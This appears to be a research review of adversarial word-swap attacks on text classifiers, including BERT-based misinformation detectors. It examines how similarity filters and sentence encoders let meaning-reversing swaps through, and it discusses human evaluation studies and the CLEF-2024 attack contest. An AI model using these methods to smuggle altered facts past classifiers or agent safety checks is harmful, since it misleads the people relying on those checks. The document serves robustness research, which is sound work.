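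When an attack uses a sentence filter, either the victim classifier or the filter's encoder may have made the mistake. Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, calls altered texts that fool the filter "second-order". An ordinary attack counts such a text as the classifier's error even if the classifier was right to change its answer.

Morris attacked the encoder that produces the similarity score, looking directly for texts that change meaning but still pass the filter. His program replaces words with their WordNet antonyms, using a language model to reject antonyms that are too unlikely in context. The attack succeeds if it changes a set number of words while the similarity score stays above the threshold.

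In one example, the program changed "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down", with a USE similarity of 0.93. The classifier's task was to decide whether the sentence follows from "Two bearded men sit side by side". It classified the original as following from this premise and correctly classified the altered sentence as contradicting it. In a film review, the program changed "please", "love" and "young" to "displease", "hate" and "old", with a similarity of 0.92. An ordinary synonym attack on the same review scored 0.96.

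TextFooler's threshold of 0.878 would have let through all three altered texts. BAE's threshold of 0.936 would have narrowly stopped the two reversals, but each contains more than one antonym, and a single antonym would normally move the sentence vector less.

Morris himself draws the milder conclusion that most adversarial examples may be genuine failures of the classifier, and that USE works as a filter. He bases this on a test of both kinds of attack on 100 texts from each of three datasets, with varying thresholds. At any given threshold, the synonym attack fooled the classifier more than twice as often as the antonym attack fooled the filter.

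The comparison probably makes the filter look better than it is. Morris counts the synonym swaps as valid because they come from WordNet, although most of PWWS's swaps from the same source used the wrong sense. His antonym attack also had to fit three antonyms into each text, although one is enough to reverse the meaning of the tweet about the hikers. Many words have no antonym, so some of the attack's failures may be due to a shortage of antonyms rather than a good filter.

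In a simpler test that didn't involve the search, the same paper reports how well the USE score separated synonym and antonym versions of 1,000 sentences. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) was 0.635, so a randomly chosen synonym version scored higher than a randomly chosen antonym version about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Newer sentence encoders

USE is an old model, so a better encoder might solve the problem. Chiang and Lee tried four others. Two small models trained on human ratings of sentence similarity separated antonyms from synonyms better than USE did, on average. One carries a warning that its sentence vectors are of low quality. That one, at least, still couldn't separate right-sense from wrong-sense synonyms. The other two, stronger general-purpose encoders, behaved much like USE. Chiang and Lee find this unsurprising because most encoders aren't trained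 to distinguish sentences that share nearly all their words.

Later tests of negation had similar results. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compares the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine recent encoders gave the negation a higher similarity score than the paraphrase, and the ninth scored them equally.

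The headline is a harder case than most. In a large set of sentence pairs that people had rated nearly equivalent, the paraphrase scored higher than the negation 77.25% of the time. For pairs rated only roughly equivalent, the negation scored higher slightly more than half the time. Adding "not" does change the encoders' scores, but on average only about as much as a moderate difference in detail does.

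Opposites seem to be harder for encoders than an added "not". *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to build test pairs that differ in only one element of meaning. A program converts a sentence into a graph of who did what to whom, makes one change, such as replacing a word with its antonym or adding a negation, and generates a new sentence from the graph. *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to English sentences that have translations in other languages. An encoder passes an item if it places the translation closer to the original English sentence than to the altered one.

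Explicit negation was consistently the easiest change to detect. Antonyms and swapped roles were harder, and no encoder got every item right. The averages cover up to 275 languages, many of them rare in training data, so they are a poor guide to how often an encoder would fail on an English tweet. The order of difficulty is more useful, and it suggests that tests with "not" may understate how often encoders miss antonym swaps such as "dead" for "alive".

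In one of the collections, accuracy was also 16.0% lower on paragraphs than on single sentences, although only one sentence in each paragraph had changed. Encoders therefore work best on short texts, but BAE hardly uses its encoder on them.

In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) offers a partial explanation. People usually change one or two words to reverse an instruction, but most of the words to restate it. A score that mainly tracks the amount of rewording will therefore rank the reversal as closer to the original than the restatement.

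Frias examined a check, used in software for AI agents, that is meant to flag rewritten instructions whose meaning has changed. It accepts any rewrite with a cosine similarity of at least 0.60 to the original. In the test, it accepted all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning and all 15 that preserved it. One of the accepted rewrites turned "Withhold the study drug" into "Administer the study drug" and scored 0.9608. The scores were least useful for weakened obligations ("must" to "should") and changed quantities or units. In both groups, the altered instructions mostly scored higher than the faithful ones, which is a bad sign for news claims that depend on a number.

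The results were better when Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared the same proportion of words with the original. Two of nine encoder set-ups then separated them fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.90. This comparison is closer to what an attack's filter does, because all the candidates for a word leave the rest of the text unchanged. A better encoder might therefore improve the filter.

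The evidence for this is thin, however. Frias used ten pairs of texts for each combination of meaning and word overlap, all short software or clinical instructions, and had one annotator. The encoder in the deployed check performed near chance even in the matched comparison. The best threshold also shifted by 0.11 to 0.56 depending on how many words the texts shared, so an attack would probably need a different threshold after nine swaps than after one.

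### A few good words among many bad ones

Even a fairly good filter passes mostly bad words if good ones are rare to begin with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a candidate set has 30 words and only one preserves the meaning. This is generous compared with the 0.08 to 0.22 right-sense synonyms per set that Chiang and Lee counted. Suppose also that the filter passes 90% of valid words and 60% of invalid ones. The expected numbers that pass are

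- valid: 1 × 0.9 = 0.9
- invalid: 29 × 0.6 = 17.4

After filtering, about 5% of the remaining words are valid (0.9 / (0.9 + 17.4)), up from 3.3% before. For half of the remaining words to be valid, the filter would have to reject about 97% of the invalid ones.

An encoder as good as the best in Frias's matched comparison would help, but not enough. If the scores of valid and invalid words follow bell curves of equal width, a filter with an AUROC of 0.90 that passes 90% of valid words still passes about 30% of invalid ones. The share of valid words among those that pass would rise to about 9%.

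These shares describe the words that the attack can try, and the search then picks among them. A sound classifier has more reason to change its answer when a swap changes the text's meaning. If invalid words were twice as likely as valid ones to change the classifier's answer, only about 2.5% of the successful swaps in the first example would be valid. When several words succeed, BAE picks the one with the highest USE score, but this does little to favour synonyms because USE scores them and antonyms about equally.

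The search also starts with the words that most affect the classifier's confidence, so the result depends on what the classifier has learned to use. The more it relies on the content of a claim, the more likely the attack is to start with words that carry the facts, such as "alive" or "north". If the classifier relies on tone or phrasing instead, the attack may leave the facts unchanged, as when "Despite" became "Given" in the propaganda sentence.

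## How often do readers agree that the meaning survived?

Published answers range from nearly always to almost never. In 2019, Jin and colleagues reported that human judges rated TextFooler's altered film reviews 0.91 out of 1 on average for similarity to the originals. The average was 0.86 on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs where a classifier must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first. In 2021, Hauser and colleagues estimated that 96% to 99% of successful attacks by TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE do not preserve meaning.

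Jin and colleagues took 100 altered sentences from each collection. Two native English speakers compared each one with its original and called it similar (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). The judges were volunteers with a university-level education who had passed a test batch. An average of 0.91 could come from 91% similar and the rest dissimilar, or from 82% similar and the rest ambiguous.

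Hauser and colleagues hired raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. For each attack, they showed raters 100 word swaps, each as two 11-word fragments, one above the other, with the changed word highlighted. Five raters per swap rated their agreement with the statement "In general, the change preserves the meaning of the text fragment" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with 4 as neutral.

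All four attacks averaged below neutral. TextFooler scored highest (3.47), followed by PWWS (2.70), BERT-Attack (2.55) and BAE (1.85). Average ratings were above 5 ("Somewhat Agree") for 24% of swaps from TextFooler, 13% from PWWS, 7% from BERT-Attack and 3% from BAE.

These percentages are for single words, while Jin and colleagues had their judges compare whole sentences. The estimate of 96% to 99% comes from a further calculation, which assumes that one bad word spoils a text. Even before that calculation, the two teams' results are far apart, and the different questions they asked probably explain much of the gap.

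### Similar texts with different meanings

"Similar" is an easy standard to meet when only a few words have changed. Replacing "alive" with "dead" in the tweet about the hikers changes one of its eleven words. Both versions describe the same search in the same place and cite the same police, so a judge could reasonably call them similar but could not say that the swap keeps the meaning.

Morris and colleagues print a random sample of TextFooler's attacks. One attack changed "hardly" to "just" in a review that called a film "always watchable yet hardly memorable". The classifier switched its label from negative to positive, which is hard to call a mistake because the swap changed the review's meaning.

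Mechanical Turk offers researchers a ready-made form for rating sentence pairs, on a scale from "Not Similar At All" to "Highly Similar". Morris and colleagues advise against using it for this purpose, because people tend to rate sentences that share many words as similar even when their meanings differ. Hauser and colleagues add that raters comparing two long documents won't bother looking for the few words that changed. This second explanation can't account for much of the 0.91, since the film reviews average only 20 words and the SNLI sentences eight.

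Morris and colleagues asked the stricter question in their own survey. They showed the original and altered texts side by side with the differences highlighted, and asked ten raters per pair to rate their agreement with the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" on a scale from 1 to 5. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, close to "not sure", and texts from the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues averaged 2.70.

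They propose that an altered text should count as preserving meaning only if its average rating is at least 4, which stands for "Agree". This is stricter than the threshold Hauser and colleagues mainly use, which is 5 out of 7, or "Somewhat Agree". "Agree" is 6 on the seven-point scale, and only 12% of TextFooler's swaps scored above 6.

The raters often disagreed. On average, 5.09 of the ten raters chose the most popular of the five answers. If they had answered at random, the largest group would have averaged about 3.8, so the ratings do contain information, but a single rater's answer is weak evidence.

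Even the stricter question has to be explained to raters. In a first test, Hauser and colleagues showed raters pairs of words without any context, and many agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning of a sentence. These raters had apparently judged whether both words fit the same sentence, which is roughly what word vectors measure. The team then added a note explaining the difference between fitting a sentence and preserving its meaning, with "Today was a good day" as the example. They also mixed in test pairs with obvious answers, such as "sofa" and "couch" or "help" and "hindrance", and rejected raters who got them wrong.

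Highlighting the changed words could make ratings of meaning preservation too low, because it draws attention to differences that someone scrolling through a feed would miss. That matters if the aim is to learn what readers notice. For text that states facts, the aim is to learn whether the claim changed, and a reader who overlooks the change can't judge that.

The largest of these surveys, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), had 378 participants and covered nine word-swapping attacks on classifiers that judge the sentiment of film and business reviews. Participants saw the original and altered texts together and rated whether the meaning was preserved as "No" (1), "Somehow" (2), "Almost" (3) or "Yes" (4). The average across all attacks was 2.11. BAE and CLARE scored lowest, at 1.7 each, and TextFooler scored 2.47.

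TextFooler appears in all four studies, which allows a rough comparison. The last column of the table converts each average to a scale from 0 to 1. For Morris and colleagues, the table uses their figure for the short film reviews that Jin and colleagues also used.

| Study | Raters per item | Raters compared | Average rating | From 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | 2 | whole sentences, for similarity | 0.91 (0 to 1) | 0.91 |
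| Morris and colleagues | 10 | whole texts, changes highlighted | 3.37 (1 to 5) | 0.59 |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | about 1 | whole texts of up to 50 words | 2.47 (1 to 4) | 0.49 |
| Hauser and colleagues | 5 | 11-word fragments, change highlighted | 3.47 (1 to 7) | 0.41 |

In the three studies where raters judged whether meaning was preserved, the results fall between 0.41 and 0.59, well below the result in the one study where they judged similarity. This doesn't prove that the wording of the question caused the gap, because the studies also differ in their raters, scales and victim classifiers, and in no study did the same people answer both questions about the same texts.

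Results vary much less between studies when the question has a checkable answer. Morris and colleagues showed raters single film reviews and asked whether each was real or computer-altered. The raters called 57% of TextFooler's texts and 18.6% of the untouched ones altered. Dyrmishi and colleagues asked nearly the same question three years later, and the figures were 61.5% for TextFooler and 21.4% for untouched texts.

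### From one word to a whole text

An attack usually changes several words. Hauser and colleagues call an attack valid only if every swap in it is valid, and they estimate the share of valid attacks among the successful ones as

Σ p(i) · vⁱ

where p(i) is the share of successful attacks that changed exactly i words, and v is the share of single swaps that raters accepted. The sum runs over all possible values of i.

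With TextFooler's v of 24%, an attack that changes one word has a 24% chance of being valid. The chance falls to 5.8% (0.24²) for two words, 1.4% for three and 0.3% for four. Nearly all valid attacks must therefore come from the few that changed only one or two words.

Hauser and colleagues report that 11% of TextFooler's adversarial examples on AG News differed from the original by one or two words. Even if each of these had changed one word and each of the others three, the valid share would be only 0.11 × 24% + 0.89 × 1.4%, or about 3.9%. On Yelp reviews, where 26% of the examples changed one or two words, the same calculation gives at most about 7%. The published estimates fit these limits: about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and around 1% for BAE.

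The sample of rated swaps was small. If 24 of 100 swaps are valid, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 34%. At 34%, 11.6% of attacks with two changes would be valid, which is twice the main estimate but still a small minority.

A more serious problem is that the formula treats swaps in the same text as independent. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that each swap affects the ones that follow, but they give two reasons to think the formula is more likely to overestimate the valid share than to underestimate it.

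One is that the last swap tends to be milder than the others. When several candidates would change the classifier's answer, every attack except PWWS picks the one with the highest sentence similarity. If the last swap is better than average, the earlier ones are worse, and unequal chances multiply to less than equal chances with the same average. For example, 34% times 14% is 4.8%, compared with 5.8% for 24% times 24%. But when an attack changes only one word, the last swap is the only swap, so the formula would give too low a figure. These attacks contribute most of the valid cases. Raters accepted swaps more often when the sentence similarity was high, but Hauser and colleagues don't report how much milder the last swap is.

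The other reason is that people are less likely to accept a text with several changes, even if each change is acceptable by itself. Hauser and colleagues present this as an assumption. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that ratings for preserved meaning fell as the share of altered words rose. This fits the assumption, but it would also happen if more swaps just meant more chances of a bad one.

Neither reason accounts for the possibility that valid swaps cluster in certain texts. Some texts are full of words with close synonyms, while others are full of names and technical terms that have none. If, for example, half of all texts allowed valid swaps 48% of the time and the other half never did, the average would still be 24%. But the chance that two swaps are both valid would rise from 5.8% to 11.5%, and the chance that three are all valid would rise from 1.4% to 5.5%. Such clustering makes the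 formula's estimates too low, and nobody has measured how strong it is.

### Asking about the finished text

The formula becomes unnecessary if raters judge the finished texts. In *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) had five people rate up to 100 successful examples for each attack and dataset, then multiplied the ordinary success rate by the share that these raters accepted. They call the result the "real" attack success rate. It is a valid success rate, meaning that it estimates the share of attacked texts on which the classifier changes its answer and readers agree that the meaning was kept.

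Two of their four datasets consist of tweets, which a classifier sorts into offensive and inoffensive or into hate speech and other speech. These are their results for TextFooler with its usual sentence encoder, USE:

| Texts | Attack success rate | Valid success rate | Successes that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 75.4% | 20.4% | 27% |
| Hate speech tweets | 69.1% | 27.0% | 39% |
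| Film reviews (short) | 96.4% | 41.5% | 43% |
| Yelp reviews | 90.5% | 7.2% | 8% |

The abstract states that up to 70% of adversarial examples should be discarded. The Yelp result implies 92%.

Raters accepted far more of these texts than the formula predicts. In the short film reviews, TextFooler changed 13.2% of the words, or between two and three words in a review of 20, and raters accepted 43% of the changed reviews. If swaps were independent, about 72% of single swaps would have to be valid to produce that rate, which is three times the share that Hauser and colleagues measured. The Yelp reviews are several times longer, so the same attack changed perhaps 16 words in each. The formula predicts that practically none of those reviews would be valid, but raters accepted 8%.

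Some of this difference may come from clustering, but Herel and colleagues also set an easier test. They asked raters whether the two texts have "similar meaning" and told them to ignore typos and grammatical problems. Raters used a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and an average of 2.5 was enough to pass. A text would pass if three raters disagreed and two strongly agreed, because its average would be 2.8.

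The valid share of TextFooler's successful attacks could be anywhere from a few percent to somewhat over 40%, depending on text length and how strict the question is. The tweets fall in the upper part of this range on the easier test. The people who rated the tweets were native speakers or had certified near-native English, and they could look up slang and cultural references, which makes their ratings more trustworthy than most.

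### When readers only check the label

In other evaluations, readers classify the altered text without seeing the original. This tests whether the label is preserved, and the results often look better than those for meaning. For TextFooler, Jin and colleagues found that the labels people gave to original and altered film reviews agreed 92% of the time.

Dyrmishi and colleagues found something similar. Participants gave the correct sentiment label to 85.9% of TextFooler's texts, not significantly different from the 88.8% for untouched reviews. But TextFooler's texts scored only 2.47 for preserved meaning, about halfway between "Somehow" and "Almost". Readers could evidently still tell whether a reviewer liked the film after the attack had garbled what the review said about it. Altering more words lowered the ratings for meaning but had no measurable effect on whether participants chose the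 right label.

Some attacks don't even preserve the label. With BAE and CLARE, participants chose the correct label only 55.4% of the time, barely better than chance. Across all nine attacks, participants mislabelled 28.1% of the altered texts. They also mislabelled 11.2% of the untouched reviews, so the attacks added about 17 percentage points.

The sampling may exaggerate how much the attacks damage meaning. Dyrmishi and colleagues grouped texts by the share of words changed, up to 40%, and sampled evenly from each group, so heavily altered texts may be more common in their survey than in an attack's normal output. Two of the genetic attacks never change more than 20% of the words, which gives them an advantage in the comparison. One of them, a faster version of the attack by Alzantot and colleagues, scored higher than TextFooler on preserving meaning, whereas Morris and colleagues had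 found the original version worse than TextFooler.

In *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), Wang, Xu and colleagues built a benchmark called AdvGLUE by applying 14 attack methods to language tasks such as judging sentiment and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They report that around 90% of the generated examples either changed the meaning or misled human annotators. Most of the rejected examples were never shown to human readers, although people often take the figure as a human judgment.

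A program first discarded 60% to 80% of the examples because they did not also fool other classifiers or because too many words had changed. An example that fools only one classifier can still fully preserve its meaning. Five annotators then labelled each remaining example, and the team kept it only if at least four of them agreed and the majority chose the original label. This step removed 30% to 40% of the remaining examples for lack of agreement and 20% to 30% because the label had changed, roughly 50% to 70% in total.

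Wang and colleagues use Fleiss' kappa to measure agreement between annotators. Kappa is 0 when annotators agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree, and values between 0.4 and 0.6 count as moderate. For the sentiment of film reviews altered by TextFooler, kappa was 0.20 before the human filtering. It was 0.50 for TextBugger, an attack that relies on misspellings such as "fo01ish". Misspelled words look worse than substituted ones, but readers can still recognise the original word.

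### What a sound rating needs

Raters should see both versions with the change highlighted and enough of the surrounding text to tell which sense of a word applies. When Hauser and colleagues showed raters only the two words, PWWS scored 3.83 out of 7, almost as high as TextFooler. When raters saw the words in context, its score fell to 2.70 because many of its synonyms matched the wrong sense of the original word.

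Researchers should ask readers about meaning and grammar separately. A single question about quality would not distinguish the ungrammatical "Three hikers find alive" from a false report. For grammar, they should ask whether the swap introduced an error, since unaltered texts contain mistakes too. Automatic checkers are a poor substitute for readers. Participants in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues reported new grammatical errors in 40.6% of altered texts, while LanguageTool found errors of any kind in only 17.7%.

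The number of raters a study needs depends on what it measures. Dyrmishi and colleagues spread their participants over some 3,000 altered texts, so most texts had about one reader. This gives useful averages for each attack but can't settle whether a particular text kept its meaning. For that, several people have to rate the same text, and the study should report how far they agreed. It should also report the share of texts that pass and the score needed to pass, because an average of 3.28 out of 5 could describe texts that are all doubtful or a mix of good and terrible ones. The raters' command of English matters too, since native speakers gave lower scores for preserved meaning than people with limited working proficiency.

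All these figures come from attacks on the classifiers in use at the time, mainly BERT, its close relatives and the simpler networks that came before. An attack on a different classifier would change different words, and often more of them. On the short film reviews, for example, TextFooler changed 14.9% of the words when it attacked an older type of network and 16.7% when it attacked BERT. Most of the texts were reviews sorted by sentiment or news items sorted by topic, and raters were never asked to check names, places or numbers.

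## What happens when the attacked text states a fact?

In two studies of misinformation classifiers, people judged altered texts in which names, places and numbers matter. One is the manual analysis in BODEGA, a benchmark by Przybyła and colleagues, and the other is a 2024 public contest that reused the benchmark.

BODEGA has four tasks. In each one a classifier labels texts as credible or non-credible, but the labels record different things.

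The partisan news task uses whole articles. Journalists rated news outlets for bias, and an article counts as non-credible if they rated its outlet hyperpartisan, whether left or right. The classifier can't look anything up, so it has to rely on style.

The propaganda task uses single sentences from newspaper articles. A sentence counts as non-credible if professional annotators marked any of 14 propaganda techniques in it, such as flag-waving, even if what it says is true.

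The fact-checking task pairs a one-sentence claim with passages from Wikipedia, and the label records whether the passages support or refute the claim. One refuted claim is "David Bowie only sold records in Jamaica", paired with a passage that estimates his sales at 140 million worldwide.

Each text in the rumour task is a Twitter thread, made up of an opening tweet and its replies joined together. A thread counts as non-credible if the opening tweet spreads a rumour, meaning information without a reliable source. Established sources later confirm some rumours, so a non-credible thread isn't necessarily false. All the threads that the attacks altered are about the 2015 shooting at the French magazine Charlie Hebdo.

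Only the fact-checking label depends directly on whether a statement is true. In the constructed tweet about the hikers, replacing "police" with "neighbours" would weaken the source and might change the rumour label, although the hikers would still be alive and in the same place. Replacing "north" with "south" would change the fact but not the source.

### The 20 best-scoring texts in each task

Przybyła and colleagues analysed 80 altered texts by hand, 20 from each task. BERT-Attack produced them all in attacks on a BiLSTM, an older and much smaller type of neural network than BERT. The texts chosen were those with the highest BODEGA scores in each task, an automatic measure that is higher when a successful attack stays closer to the original. BERT-Attack changed the BiLSTM's classification of 79% to 98% of the roughly 400 texts per task, so the sample covers only the top-scoring 5% or 6%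 of its successes.

The table shows how many of the 20 texts had a large change in meaning. The average lengths come from Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), who attacked the same four collections in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*.

| Task | What the label records | Average length in words | Large changes of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
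| Rumours | whether the opening tweet has a reliable source | 146 | 8 of 20 |
| Fact-checking | whether the evidence supports the claim | 47 | 5 of 20 |
| Partisan news | the outlet's bias | 314 | 1 of 20 |
| Propaganda | use of a propaganda technique | 22 | 0 of 20 |

Przybyła and colleagues count large changes as failures, because the original credibility label may no longer apply. They count the other 66 out of 80, or 82.5%, as successes.

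That figure reflects labels more than meaning. Only 23 of the 80 texts were fully synonymous with their originals. Another 13 had typographic changes, such as a question mark in place of a comma, and nine had grammatical ones. The remaining 21 successes were six small changes in meaning and 15 "local" changes, which were confined to unimportant sentences. If the altered text must assert what the original did, between 56% and 75% of the texts pass, depending on how many of the local changes were only grammatical or typing errors.

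Eight of the 20 fact-checking texts had typographic changes, which are not really word swaps. The fact-checking texts do worse when these eight are left out. Of the other 12, five changed a lot in meaning and two changed slightly.

### East Aleppo and 1986

One altered article from the partisan news task reports that the Syrian army has retaken Aleppo. BERT-Attack changed "east Aleppo" to "south Aleppo" in the first sentence, and the classifier's output changed. Przybyła and colleagues classify this as a local change, and therefore as a success. The headline still says all of Aleppo is back under government control, and the article continues for several hundred words in the same partisan tone. But it now misstates which part of the city the army has just taken.

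In the fact-checking task, an attack changed the year from 1986 to 1987 in a claim that *Hannah and Her Sisters* is an American film from 1986. The Wikipedia passage next to the claim still gave the year as 1986. Przybyła and colleagues classify this as a large change, and therefore a failure.

Both swaps insert a sister term and change a detail that a reader could check. For someone following the war, the wrong part of Aleppo probably matters more than a film date that is off by a year. The two swaps fall into different categories because the label depends on the year in one task but not on the location in the other. Both count as successes in an ordinary attack success rate.

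### Why rumours and claims do worst

Przybyła and colleagues attribute the difference between partisan news and rumours to redundancy. A news article repeats its message and sentiment throughout, so a single wrong word leaves the overall message intact. A rumour thread gives its news in the opening tweet, and the replies often move on to other subjects. In one thread, the opening tweet shares cartoons "drawn & shared in solidarity" with the magazine, and a reply brings up war profiteers and Princess Diana. BERT-Attack changed the phrase to "contributed & held in friendship", and a reader can't recover the original wording from the replies.

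Two of BODEGA's printed examples show that a reader can detect a changed fact from the replies in some threads but not in others. One thread opens with a minister's statement that three gunmen took part in the attack. People argue about Islam in the replies, but nobody repeats the number or the source. If an adversarial edit changed "three" to "five", a reader could not tell from the thread. The other thread opens with reports that the suspects have been killed. Several replies quote that sentence in full, and one person is pleased that there will be no trial. If an adversarial edit changed "killed" to "freed" in the opening tweet alone, a reader could tell from the replies.

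Redundancy also can't explain the propaganda results. These texts are single sentences with an average of 22 words, which leaves little room for repetition, yet none of the 20 had a large change in meaning. The features the classifier relies on seem to matter more here. Przybyła and colleagues think it relies on stylistic features, so an attack can succeed without changing the facts. In a sentence about hurricane damage in Puerto Rico, BERT-Attack only had to change "homes" to "houses", and the number of destroyed homes, about 70,000, stayed the same.

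In fact-checking, repetition can even make a swap more harmful. The claim about the film and the evidence passage next to it both give the year, and the label depends on whether they agree. Changing the year in just one of them makes the claim contradict its evidence, whereas an article that repeats a fact can still convey it despite one wrong word.

The categories also make changes to partisan news look smaller. An article's label describes its outlet's bias, and changing one word can hardly make that label wrong, so a swap in an article rarely counts as large. The "local" category, which covers 13 of the 20 partisan articles, applies only to texts with many sentences. Counting changed facts instead might show a much smaller gap between articles and threads.

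With only 20 texts per task, the difference between eight rumours and five claims could easily be chance, but the difference between eight rumours and no propaganda sentences probably isn't. All 80 texts come from one attack on one weak classifier, so the pattern may not hold for other attacks or classifiers.

### The 2024 contest

*Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports on a contest called InCrediblAE, in which six teams attacked classifiers for BODEGA's four tasks and a fifth about COVID-19 tweets. Each task had three classifiers, and the organisers revealed the third only a week before the deadline. It was a version of RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, that they had trained on BERT-Attack's output to make it harder to fool.

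The official ranking used the average BODEGA score over all 15 combinations of task and classifier. The organisers also wanted human judgments of meaning, and chose the fact-checking task because even small changes can alter what a claim means. For each team, they randomly drew 100 successful attacks against the specially trained classifier, for a total of 600 pairs of texts.

Two people judged each pair, one from a participating team and one from the organisers. They saw the differences highlighted and decided whether the altered text preserved the meaning, changed it or made no sense. Examples of changed meaning in the instructions include a different year, name or location. One sample pair replaces "setting" with "background" in a sentence about Tolkien's Middle-earth, which preserves the meaning. Another changes the false claim that Carol Danvers, a Marvel character, is a real person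 into the true claim that she is fictional.

These instructions suit text that states facts better than a general question about similarity, because they direct the judges to the facts. Agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa (the two-judge counterpart of Fleiss' kappa) of 0.52. A third judge from the organisers settled disagreements. One weakness of the design is that half of the original judges belonged to competing teams and so had an interest in the outcome. CheckThat! Lab's *CLEF2024 InCrediblAE Manual Evaluation Dataset* makes the judged pairs public, so other researchers can check the verdicts or apply a different standard.

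The table compares the official ranking with the judges' verdicts. The last three columns refer only to fact-checking texts and the specially trained classifier.

| Team | What it changed | Official rank (average score) | Attack success rate | Meaning preserved | Valid success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFact | words | 1 (0.75) | 100% | 11% | 11% |
| TextTrojaners | words | 2 (0.71) | 100% | 7% | 7% |
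| TurQUaz | characters | 3 (0.49) | 100% | 62% | 62% |
| Palöri | words | 4 (0.48) | 100% | 14% | 14% |
| MMU_NLP | characters and words | 5 (0.38) | 68% | 96% | 65% |
| SINAI | characters | 6 (0.35) | 50% | 99% | 50% |

The judges' ranking is almost the reverse of the official one. The top two teams in the official ranking preserved the meaning in 11% and 7% of the judged pairs, while the last-place team preserved it in 99%.

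The official ranking covers 15 combinations and the judges saw only one, which could explain some of the mismatch. But the automatic scores for that one combination match the judges' order even less. TextTrojaners comes first with 0.82, OpenFact second with 0.80 and SINAI last with 0.44.

SINAI relied on changing individual characters, while MMU_NLP both changed characters and replaced words. Changing a character doesn't alter the claim as long as readers can still recognise the word. TurQUaz also changed characters, but the judges found that many of its texts made no sense. The judges rated only meaning, and Przybyła and colleagues note in the overview that real readers may distrust a text that looks distorted.

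### What the word-swapping teams changed

*OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues, 2024) describes how the winning team chose its methods by comparing the BODEGA scores of several attacks. On fact-checking texts with the specially trained classifier, a modified BERT-Attack backed up by a genetic attack scored 0.70, and a search using counter-fitted vectors, with TextFooler as a backup, scored 0.71. CLARE scored 0.79, so the team used it.

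Choosing CLARE probably made reversals more likely, because it doesn't use counter-fitted vectors to exclude listed antonyms. The score the team was trying to maximise gave them no reason to prefer the safer method.

After receiving the judges' instructions, Lewoniewski and colleagues looked through some of their own altered texts. About half the changes introduced false information, as when "Teck was a professional athlete" became "Teck was a professional maid". About a quarter negated the original, as when "Grease did not have a soundtrack" became "Grease did include a soundtrack". Another 10% failed in other ways, such as lost information, stray French words or nonsense. Only about 15% fully preserved the meaning, close to the judges' figure of 11%.

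Lewoniewski and colleagues' figure of a quarter is far higher than the share of reversals in Chiang and Lee's study of AG News, where antonyms made up well under 1% of BAE's swaps. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Lewoniewski and colleagues give rough shares for a sample of unstated size that doesn't seem to be limited to fact-checking. They also count any negation, while Chiang and Lee counted only dictionary antonyms.

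Even so, the difference is in the expected direction. A reversal can turn a refuted claim into a supported one, so reversals should help a search more against a fact-checking classifier than against a topic classifier.

Lewoniewski and colleagues defend their results by noting that the texts they attacked average six sentences, so if one sentence changes meaning, most of the text still means what it did. This is essentially the redundancy argument, and it is reasonable for a partisan article. But in a fact-checking text, the altered sentence may be the claim itself, and the unchanged evidence around it can't make up for that.

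Guzman Piedrahita, Fazla and Krauter (2024) initially expected their attack, BeamAttack, to preserve meaning. In their contest paper, *TextTrojaners at CheckThat! 2024*, they wrote that a masked language model helps ensure that "the resulting sentence remains semantically correct". BeamAttack hides a word and tries the replacements that RoBERTa ranks as most likely, and it can also delete the word. At each step, it keeps several promising versions of the text instead of only the best one. In most of their set-ups, it continues until ten versions change the classifier's answer, then selects the one that scores highest on an automatic measure of similarity to the original.

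The judges found that 7% of the resulting texts preserved the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. In their 2025 paper, Fazla and colleagues suggest that the changed meanings come from RoBERTa, which is not given the hidden word and may produce its opposite. They suspect that deleting words causes much of the nonsense. Replacing words can also produce nonsense, as when "Rage Against the Machine stopped being together" became "Rage Against the Machine stopped being pants".

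Choosing the most similar of ten versions evidently didn't solve the problem. If nearly every version that changes the classifier's answer also changes the meaning, the ten may not include one that preserves it.

BeamAttack's edits to fact-checking texts were short. The texts averaged 257 characters, and the altered versions had an average character similarity of 0.97 to the originals, which amounts to an edit of about eight characters, or one or two words. The 7% is therefore best compared with the ratings for single swaps in the survey by Hauser and colleagues. That survey used different questions and texts, but its raters also accepted few of the words that BERT-Attack and BAE had taken from a masked language model.

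Fazla and colleagues also counted which words BeamAttack inserted across all five tasks. "Facts" appeared in 559 cases, "advertisement" in 488 and "nazis" in 137. They suspect that "advertisement" signals commercial intent to the classifier and that "facts" suggests factual content. Such words are unlikely to be synonyms of what they replaced, but they help the attack by pushing the classifier towards a different answer.

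### From 100% to about 10%

Each valid success rate in the table is the attack success rate multiplied by the share of judged successes that preserved the meaning. For MMU_NLP, this is 0.68 × 0.96, or about 65%. The contest did not rank teams this way. By this measure, the three teams that changed characters reach 50% to 65%, while the three that only changed words fall from 100% to between 7% and 14%.

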